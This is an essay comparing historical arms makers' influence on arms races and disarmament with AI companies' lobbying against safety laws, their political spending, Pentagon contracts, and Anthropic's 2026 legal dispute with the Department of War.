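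Shearer spent six weeks at Geneva, where he gave journalists a daily sheet of naval statistics. Wythe Williams of The New York Times, quoted in Time in 1929, recalled that hardly any correspondent felt able to ignore it, and that even the British ones had to admit the figures were correct. Shearer also wrote from Geneva to an official of the Church Peace Union, falsely claiming that he did not represent "any company of any kind".

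William Bridgeman, one of Britain's two chief delegates, accused him of "gross misrepresentation" intended to stir up ill feeling against Britain, according to *Against Britain*, a newspaper report of October 1929. Bridgeman complained in particular about the treatment of his statement that Britain would not dispute the American claim to parity, meaning a navy equal to Britain's.

Bethlehem's managers said they ended Shearer's employment soon after learning of it in December 1927. But the Nye Committee found that shipbuilders were still paying him in 1929, and that he promoted a war scare with England during this period. The shipbuilders also paid for a pamphlet in which he attacked private citizens, including Franklin Roosevelt.

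The arrangement became public in 1929, when Shearer sued the three companies for $257,655 on top of the $51,230 he said they had already paid him. Hoover, by then president, said that Americans had every right to engage in open propaganda, but that companies with naval contracts must not "secretly attempt to influence public opinion or public officials". The shipbuilders replied that they had hired Shearer only as an observer. Senator William Borah, whose resolution led to a Senate inquiry, asked whether they were "living in an intellectual cave". Bethlehem's own letter weakens their defence. Its president wrote that he had soon discovered that Shearer had been a propagandist for years, so the executive who hired him could presumably have discovered it too.

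### Whether Shearer wrecked the conference

Shearer boasted that eight cruisers were under construction because of him, and that the failure at Geneva had brought a 71-ship programme before Congress. His claims about his own influence are unreliable because he wanted payment for it. The governments also had a serious disagreement that he had not caused.

*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) describes the dispute in detail. The British wanted seventy cruisers, fifteen heavy and fifty-five light, to protect their empire's sea routes. The Americans wanted to limit each fleet to a total of 300,000 to 400,000 tons of cruisers, and to have twenty-five heavy cruisers with eight-inch guns. Lord Cecil, the other chief British delegate, said that Britain could not accept less than 465,000 tons for the period up to 1936. The British also wanted smaller guns on most cruisers, while the Americans needed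 ships that could fight far from their few overseas bases.

American naval officers did much to prevent a compromise. When Hugh Gibson, who led the delegation, drafted a telegram suggesting fifteen heavy cruisers instead of twenty-five, Admirals Hilary Jones and Frank Schofield persuaded him not to send it. Schofield thought the country could "quite well afford to break up the conference". He then rewrote the telegram about the Anglo-Japanese compromise, leaving out the arguments for concessions. In London, Winston Churchill and the head of the navy, Admiral David Beatty, were just as stubborn. The Cabinet called its delegates home for consultations and insisted on the smaller guns, and Cecil resigned soon after the conference collapsed.

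Fanning gives most weight to the two heads of government, Calvin Coolidge and Stanley Baldwin, neither of whom wanted an agreement enough to push one through. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, also treats the quarrel over cruisers as the main cause of the failure, and finds that most British ministers preferred failure to accepting the American demands. But he adds that sensational press coverage created suspicion, which made the conference harder.

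Shearer may have contributed to that suspicion. Drew Pearson, a journalist who had been at Geneva, told the Senate inquiry that Shearer appeared to be a real influence against Anglo-American goodwill, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929). But British ministers also gave reporters ample reason for suspicion through their own statements. Bridgeman publicly equivocated about parity, and the Foreign Secretary told Parliament that the Americans were entitled to whatever parity "their needs require", which left open whether they needed parity.

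It's also unclear whether Shearer was influencing the navy or working for it. He testified that Admiral William Pratt had urged him to go to Geneva and that the navy had supplied him with secret information. As of 1936, the navy had not denied that he had confidential documents in Geneva. Pearson saw him with the naval experts many times. But Jones, who helped to block Gibson's concession, said he had never spoken to Shearer. Williams named Jones and Gibson as the only Americans in the delegation who were not on good terms with Shearer. The admirals had strong views about cruisers and would probably have defended those views just as firmly if Shearer had not gone to Geneva.

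The Geneva conference's failure did help the shipbuilders. The navy asked Congress for 71 ships at a cost of $725 million, and after strong opposition from peace groups it settled for 15 cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Shearer handed out pamphlets in the Capitol supporting the smaller bill, reusing much of his material from Geneva. Fanning thinks that many congressmen voted for the bill because the conference had failed and because they resented a naval agreement between Britain and France, and both reasons would have existed without the pamphlets.

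Shearer's lawsuit then helped supporters of naval limits. Hoover used the scandal to win public support for a new conference, and in 1930 the three powers signed a treaty in London that limited cruisers.

### Weakening the rules on the arms trade

The arms makers' quieter work on trade rules probably achieved more. In 1925 governments met at Geneva to draw up a convention on the international arms traffic, based on requiring exporters to have a licence. The U.S. Senate committee found that arms makers knew the names of the American military delegates several weeks before the public did. One of those delegates told the companies he thought licensing was undesirable.

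Before the conference, officials met at the Department of Commerce, with Du Pont's representatives present, to consider the manufacturers' objections, and drew up reservations to the draft. According to State Department papers that the committee chose not to publish, the American delegation then weakened the draft in two important ways. Du Pont's representatives later said that the final text would cause exporters "some few inconveniences" but would not hamper them much.

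This is better evidence of influence than anything Shearer claimed, because it connects the companies' objections to an official meeting and then to changes in the text. But the committee did not specify the two changes, so its findings don't show whether they matched what the companies had asked for. The War Department also had its own reasons for wanting to protect arms exports. Too few governments ratified the convention for it to come into force.

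American arms makers also fought limits in Congress. In 1932–33 Hoover supported a law that would have allowed embargoes on arms exports. A du Pont representative saw no reason to worry about Hoover and the "cooky pushers" in the State Department. The Senate nevertheless passed the proposal without opposition. Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut then had it reconsidered and killed it, and the munitions companies and their association thanked him. Congress did not stop arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other, until 1934.

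The embargo is a good candidate for the weak form of the merchants-of-death thesis, because it had already passed the Senate when the companies opposed it, and it then failed. But the War Department also opposed the embargo, and a letter of thanks doesn't prove that Bingham acted for the companies.

### AI companies and safety laws

The limits AI companies have fought so far are mostly domestic laws, and one of their main arguments against them has been the rivalry with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation significantly slows companies, and that the extra speed improves national security more than the lost oversight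 harms it.

Abiri disputes all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country could permanently give up safeguards for an advantage that disappears within months. He thinks clear rules can even help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, which would harm the country that deregulates as well as its rivals. When one country drops its rules, others have a reason to drop theirs, and all end up less safe. This would be similar to weakening restraint on both sides in Richardson's equations.

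His evidence on how quickly rivals catch up is a good answer to claims that a lead will last many years. It is less effective against the dominance doctrine, under which a lead of even a few months could be decisive. His case that regulation costs little relies heavily on studies of environmental rules, and the cost of making car engines cleaner may be a poor guide to the cost of a law that could delay a model's release. Some AI companies have spent money opposing regulation, which suggests they expect it to be expensive for them, though it wouldn't necessarily be expensive for the country.

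The first major fight came in California in 2024. A bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because AI mattered to national security and American competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Several members of Congress and prominent academics had also opposed it, so the veto can't be attributed to the companies alone.

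Supporters of overriding state AI laws invoked China more openly. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from these laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and presented this, like its other proposals, as part of the competition with China. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that the ban's supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

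The Senate vote shows how weak the argument could be even in a Congress where many politicians spoke of an AI race. Many senators evidently worried about Chinese AI but still wanted their states to be able to regulate American companies.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Some AI companies and investors then used super PACs to try to change who sat in Congress. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. When it launched in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Greg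 Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. This figure excludes state elections, for which Meta had set up its own committees.

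| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District, June 2026 | Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Senate election, South Carolina, November 2026 | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. His defeat was a doubtful success for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won the seat. Most Republicans whom either network had supported in close races also lost.

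According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the super PACs changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash from both parties. Chow, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

But election results can understate what the money achieved. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and nobody else would see that effect. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it was unlikely to change the result but may have gained the goodwill of future lawmakers. It still had just over $20 million after the election.

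### Companies that asked for rules

The Nye Committee found no record of any munitions company supporting a proposal to limit arms. The record of AI companies is more mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

Anthropic has been more consistent in supporting some regulation. After asking for changes to SB 1047 and getting many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. These rules were not very burdensome for Anthropic, which already published a safety policy, but it supported them when several of its competitors wanted no state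 rules.

Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law was more controversial. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required model evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

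A company that drafts a safety law can therefore also limit how far the law goes. Du Pont's representatives saw a similar result in 1925, when governments agreed on a convention that the company could accept. But du Pont was trying to weaken someone else's proposal, whereas Anthropic's bill would not have replaced any comparable federal law. Whether the bill would have strengthened or weakened regulation depends on what Congress would otherwise have passed and which state laws the bill would have overridden.

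### Limits between countries

Even a strict domestic safety law differs from an arms limit. A law like SB 53 applies to American companies whatever China does and doesn't restrict how capable their models can become. A closer counterpart to the Geneva conference would be an agreement between the United States and China to limit their development or use of AI. The two governments have not publicly negotiated a general limit on AI development, so companies have had no such treaty to oppose.

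Some AI companies have helped with early international contacts on AI risks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese AI experts in 2023, also in Geneva, to discuss the risks of AI and research on making it safe. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish plans for handling severe risks.

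None of this committed a company to give up a sale or delay a model in return for the same commitment from a rival country's companies. But as far as the Nye Committee could discover, du Pont and the shipbuilders did not do even this much. Anthropic's support for chip controls should not count as a further example, because those controls are meant to slow only the rival, whereas the cruiser treaty would have restricted the American fleet as well.

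Companies that defeat safety laws at home may also make an international agreement harder to reach, even if they never lobby at the talks. Before agreeing to limits, each government would want to know that the other could inspect its own developers and make them comply. A country with no reporting requirements or trained inspectors would find that hard to promise.

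## Government contracts, subsidies and mutual dependence

A government may keep ordering weapons to preserve the factories that make them. A battleship yard takes years to equip and staff, and a navy that lets one close in a quiet decade may badly need it in the next crisis. So the navy places some orders to keep the yard open, and the yard's owners, workers and local politicians organise to keep those orders coming. In Richardson's equations, these orders add to standing demand, *g*, because they continue whatever the rival does, though the rival may still respond to the ships.

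### The Admiralty's contractors

Britain gave its arms makers little of this protection after the Boer War. War Office orders for guns and munitions from private firms fell from £11.6 million in 1900–01 to £1.6 million in 1904–05, according to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, while orders from the state's ordnance factories fell much less. Trevor Dawson of Vickers complained that the company had spent heavily on its works during the war and then received almost nothing more from the government.

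The firms recruited people the government trusted to try to make it harder for the government to stop buying from them. Hadfields, a Sheffield steelmaker, put Admiral Sir Archibald Douglas on its board in 1907, and he helped arrange Admiralty contracts over the next three years. When Reginald Bacon left the navy to run the Coventry Ordnance Works, the First Sea Lord, Sir John Fisher, told the minister that it was "very unpleasant our officers being seduced".

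Connections did not always bring orders. In 1906 the Clyde shipbuilder Beardmore had just finished a large naval yard, but the Admiralty asked it to bid only for hulls. A Beardmore director, the Marquess of Graham, wrote privately to the minister that the company had "sunk an enormous amount of capital" in the yard and deserved a chance at government work. The Admiralty then let Beardmore bid for engines too, but gave it no firm contracts for engines or heavy guns until naval spending rose after 1909.

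That rise changed the relationship between the Admiralty and its private suppliers. The navy's orders for guns and munitions from private firms grew from £0.8 million in 1908–09 to £5.2 million in 1913–14, when they made up 78 percent of the total. The Admiralty also began placing its own contracts, taking over from a War Office department that had insisted on open competition. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis call the result a naval industrial complex, in which the Admiralty and a small group of firms worked closely together. They conclude that the firms supplied the ships that let Britain outbuild Germany, and that they did not profiteer.

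The conclusion about ships is well supported, since British yards needed about 27 months to build a dreadnought and German yards about 36. The conclusion about profiteering is less certain, because Vickers's trebled profits could reflect more orders, higher prices or both. The two leading firms had also largely stopped competing with each other. According to Arming All Sides' *Brothers in Arms*, Vickers and Armstrongs agreed in 1902 to exchange designs freely for British work, and in 1913 to share their business equally worldwide. They reportedly cut their prices together to keep Coventry out of the market for field guns, which would have saved the government money while the lower prices lasted.

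The firms expanded to meet the new demand. By early 1911 Armstrongs had spent £500,000 clearing a site for another naval yard. Once the yard existed, the company needed orders to fill it. It would presumably have pressed for them if the naval race had eased, but war began in 1914 before this could be tested.

### Krupp and German officials

The German navy depended on Krupp more heavily than the Admiralty did on any one British company. Krupp made the navy's big guns and shared the production of heavy armour with only one other German works. Admiral Tirpitz resented the prices and at times threatened to set up a state armour plant, but he never built one. Krupp also gave money to help launch the German Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet. Tirpitz already wanted that fleet and ran a publicity office to promote it, so Krupp's money probably contributed little to the fleet's growth.

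In 1913 Karl Liebknecht, who also exposed the planted story about French machine guns, revealed that Krupp's Berlin office had been paying junior officials for confidential papers. The office passed the information to company headquarters in reports code-named "Kornwalzer". Courts convicted several of the officials, the Krupp agent who had paid them and one of the company's directors.

The scandal proved corruption, but it is weak evidence that Krupp sped up the arms race. The officials worked mainly for the army, and Krupp wanted information from them about contracts and competitors' prices. That information would have helped Krupp win orders the government already meant to place, and perhaps charge more for them.

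### Keeping firms alive between the wars

After 1918 the British government had far more arms-making capacity than it wanted to pay for. The historian Joanna Spear concludes that between 1855 and 1955 the relationship of Vickers and Armstrongs with the British state moved from "independence to interdependence". Phillips (2023), in *Review of The Business of Armaments*, finds this convincing but wishes Spear had paid more attention to the many officers who joined the firms. In 1927, for example, General Sir Noel Birch moved directly from Master General of the Ordnance, the head of army weapons supply, to the board of Vickers-Armstrongs.

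Even so, Spear found almost no discussion between the government and industry of what a war with Nazi Germany would require. Officers like Birch may have helped win particular contracts, but their moves evidently did not give the two sides a common plan.

Miller describes a more effective kind of access. In the 1930s, a few industrialists led by Lord Weir and Sir James Lithgow advised the government's supply planners and saw secret information about how Britain would mobilise. Miller thinks their advice was honest and useful. The industrialists also used what they learned to build a business empire at a fraction of the normal cost.

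The warship builders outside this circle formed the price-fixing ring that the Royal Commission failed to find. Through the ring's inflated prices, the Admiralty in effect paid later for some of the capacity it had declined to pay for openly in the 1920s.

The American solution was more likely to speed up arms races than high prices were. The Nye Committee found that the War Department encouraged exports. Foreign customers therefore helped to pay for American capacity, and their new weapons worried their neighbours. British firms got much less government help with exports, at least in Latin America, Asia and Turkey, where Phillips reports that they mostly managed without it.

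After the Cold War, the Pentagon let capacity shrink. At a dinner in 1993, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told executives from the leading contractors to expect lasting cuts. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how mergers then reduced more than 75 firms to five. Those five now receive about a third of the money the department commits to contracts each year.

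### The Pentagon's AI suppliers

AI companies grew without depending on military orders. Lauren Dailey, who bought technology for the Pentagon, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley. The department has since become a more important buyer. In the summer of 2025 its AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, though the companies may receive much less. By the spring of 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others had signed further agreements to put their AI on classified networks.

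Defence software firms depend on the government much more. Palantir started with about $2 million from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund, and has received at least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department since 2008. Its Maven system, which analyses battlefield information and helps to identify targets, recently became a "program of record", so it can expect long-term funding. In 2025 Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, took over Microsoft's army headset programme, worth up to about $22 billion.

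The Bulletin examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business, which together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The five big contractors receive much more for defence work and spend much more on lobbying.

Naval officers once joined Hadfields and Vickers, and people now move often in both directions between the government and these companies. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the army, and Christian Brose, formerly staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, is Anduril's chief strategy officer. In 2025 the army also commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Palantir's Shyam Sankar and Meta's Andrew Bosworth. Unlike Birch, who had to leave the War Office before he could work for Vickers, they kept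 their company jobs.

### Public money for chips and data centres

Governments also support AI companies without buying anything from them. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state $928 million in fiscal year 2023. In November 2025 the federal government lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.

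The closest parallel to keeping a shipyard open is the US government's investment in Intel, the main American company that both designs and manufactures advanced processors. In August 2025, when Intel was losing money and customers, the government took a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants. The government wanted advanced chips made in the United States, and few companies could make them.

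Model developers have not been able to claim to be irreplaceable. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The next month its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Trump's adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would take its place.

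Defence accounts for only a small part of most AI companies' revenue, so these subsidies mainly support commercial computing. But a data centre, like a gun factory, is expensive to leave idle. If commercial demand fell sharply, its owners would have the same reason to look for government work that Vickers had in the 1920s.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers fell out over how far the supplier could limit military use of its product. Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts of the early history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

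American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

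In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) told Anthropic it had to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude to join a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

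In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable.

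The government argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how to fight. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode.

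On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to label Claude a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

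The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formalized the label on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company opposes labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and has asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

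OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause but said the deal still ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and some of its own staff involved. On 2 March the two sides addressed one of Amodei's main concerns by adding a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

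The weapons clause is looser and mostly repeats limits the government already has. It forbids OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in those rules as they stood when it signed. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle, but a model in the cloud could in principle direct a weapon over a dependable data link, and OpenAI would have to rely on its monitoring to detect this.

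### The litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures that month. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it. She struck down one of the two supply chain labels and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

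The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority held that the law covered any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have no hidden switch, but reasoned that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military will need new versions. They found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

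On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and excluding it from defence work.

### Who depends on whom

The government depended on Claude more than its public statements suggested. It gave itself up to six months to stop using a product it had called a security risk. Just after announcing that label, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here". When Lin ruled in August, officials were discussing working with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos.

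But the department could manage without Anthropic, whereas the Admiralty needed Vickers-Armstrong, which in 1933 was the only private maker of warship gun turrets. OpenAI signed with the department on the day of the deadline, and other companies soon followed. The military may come to depend heavily on AI companies as a group but still be able to replace any one of them, which gives each company a reason to accept terms it dislikes.

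The Pentagon had more power over Anthropic through the label than through its own orders. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The label could drive away business because other companies feared for their own defence contracts. Amodei (2026) tried to reassure them in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the label applied only to the use of Claude directly in work for the department.

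The government wanted fewer limits on military use of Anthropic's models and punished the company for keeping them. The merchants-of-death thesis would predict the opposite, a company pressing weapons on a reluctant government. But Anthropic was generally a willing supplier. Amodei boasted that it had been the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, and the two uses it refused were a small part of what the Pentagon wanted.

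### Whether the contracts created the demand

The Pentagon wanted commercial AI before most of these companies sought its business. In 2015 the defence secretary, Ash Carter, went to Stanford University to ask technologists for help and opened an office nearby to buy from them. His deputy, Robert Work, wanted AI and automation to offset Chinese and Russian advances. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. The department continued with other suppliers, so the programme did not owe its existence to one firm's salesmanship.

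Lobbying grew mostly after Carter's invitation, which suggests that the companies were following demand, but the timing would be much the same if they were also adding to demand.

The companies have had more visible success in changing how the Pentagon buys. Palantir sued the army in 2016 to win a contract, relying on a law that requires the department to look for commercial products before developing its own. Its executives and other technology companies later pressed for wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the usual rules on competition and oversight. The department made about 1,700 of these awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, and in 2025 Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Pentagon officials had also promoted the agreements, so the companies already had some support inside the department.

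The government may buy more when buying is easier. These agreements let a company go from a prototype to full production without another competition, so a successful trial can become a lasting programme before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon procurement, encouraged their use in some cases but warned of corruption and badly written contracts. The department's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

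Investors are now adding to the pressure. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, and the companies that received it will need customers. Unlike Google or OpenAI, many of them have no large commercial business, so they would probably lobby hardest to revive the Pentagon's interest in AI if it faded.

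## What historians concluded about arms makers and arms races

Most historians now think that governments drove the arms races before the two world wars and that private arms makers played a smaller part. They think the firms had more influence on the building of navies than of armies, and more in countries that imported weapons than in the great powers. Their view counts against the strong form of the merchants-of-death thesis. The weak form, that the firms made races already under way faster or more expensive, has fared better, partly because hardly anyone has been able to measure the size of that effect.

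### Trebilcock's revision

The Cambridge historian Clive Trebilcock attacked the interwar critics in *Legends of the British Armaments Industry, 1890-1914* (1970). In a passage that Grant quotes, he called their work "obsessed with the 'arms traffic'" and said it neglected the industry itself. The exposés are full of agents, bribes and secret deals, but contain less about what the factories made and what it cost to keep them open, which would explain why a firm chased foreign orders. The German historian Michael Epkenhans supplies some of this industrial detail in *Grundprobleme des Verhältnisses von Staat, Militär und Rüstungsindustrie in Deutschland, 1871–1933*, where he reports that only 16,300 of Krupp's 82,500 workers were employed on arms orders in 1914.

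Trebilcock argued that bribery depended more on the country than on the product. This could be tested by checking whether companies selling locomotives in the same capitals also had to pay bribes. If they did, arms makers were no more corrupt than other exporters. But they could still have done more to fuel arms races, because new weapons are more likely than new locomotives to alarm neighbouring countries.

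He was blunter in *Merchant of death* (1971), a review of a biography of William Armstrong. He called the merchant of death a myth, and praised the biographer for seeing that governments and human psychology are enough to cause modern wars. He added that people at the time, including the arms makers, saw great guns and battleships as deterrents. That would explain how Armstrong could sell weapons to foreign powers and still be a national hero. The sales may still have been harmful, because a battleship bought as a deterrent gives the buyer's neighbours reason to worry.

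### The race between armies

The arms race that led most directly to war in 1914 was between armies. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about 50 percent between 1908 and 1913. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson 2016) attributes most of the increase to land forces and considers three possible causes: new technology, domestic pressure (including from arms makers), and reactions to rival states.

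Technology explains little of the increase, because the armies had bought most of their magazine rifles and quick-firing field guns before the increase began. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets. The armies were competing mainly to have more trained men and to mobilise faster. Germany passed army laws in 1912 and 1913, Austria-Hungary in 1912 and 1914, France in 1913 and Russia in 1914. A law like France's, which kept conscripts in service for a third year, was worth much less to an arms maker than a new class of battleship.

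These laws were expensive and took sons from families and workers from employers, so they tended to be unpopular. Stevenson judges that business lobbyists were "too weak unaided" to force up targets for military production. Most of the big private firms were more committed to warships than to army supply, and even Krupp made higher profits from naval guns than from land artillery. Yet in the winter of 1911–12 the German government moved its spending priority from battleships to the army, which suggests it was not following the arms makers' wishes.

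Stevenson gives most weight to reactions between the two alliances, Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France and Russia on the other. But he points out that mutual reaction can't explain how a race starts, which he attributes to changes in Russia. Its defeat by Japan in 1905 left it unable to threaten central Europe, which weakened the case for larger German and Austro-Hungarian armies. A run of good harvests from 1909 filled the Russian treasury, and in 1910 Russia reorganised its army to mobilise faster. The planners had no particular enemy in mind, but German and Austrian officers noticed the faster mobilisation.

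A series of diplomatic crises turned this concern into legislation. Russia had to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909 because the Russian army was in no condition to fight, and Russia's leaders resolved to rearm. The Moroccan crisis of 1911 suggested to German leaders that their navy was of little use for pressuring other countries. Serbia seized Ottoman territory in the Balkan war of 1912–13 and became more dangerous to Austria-Hungary. Hungarian politicians then stopped blocking army increases. The war also encouraged Germany to pass its 1913 army law, and France responded by lengthening military service.

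War plans made it more important to have troops ready early. Germany intended to attack France first, which would work only if Russia mobilised slowly. French loans and planning had helped Russia mobilise faster, and in 1913 the two allies agreed on railways that would eventually carry Russian troops to the front up to 30 percent faster. France meanwhile adopted a plan for an immediate offensive, which required more trained men at the start of a war.

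David Herrmann's *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996) covers the same race. According to 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy*, he describes the growth of armies in the first years of the century as a "steady peacetime development", with military leaders more conscious of the constraints on them than of any need to expand quickly. The big arms makers were in business throughout these years, so their wish for orders can't by itself explain why army budgets grew slowly for most of a decade and then jumped. The firms may still have made the jump larger.

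An earlier arms race, on land, supports the same point. Between 1887 and 1893, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia all enlarged their armies during a run of crises. After the crises passed, French military spending grew more slowly, and the peacetime strength of the German army hardly changed for some years. The race levelled off even though arms makers wanted work as much as ever.

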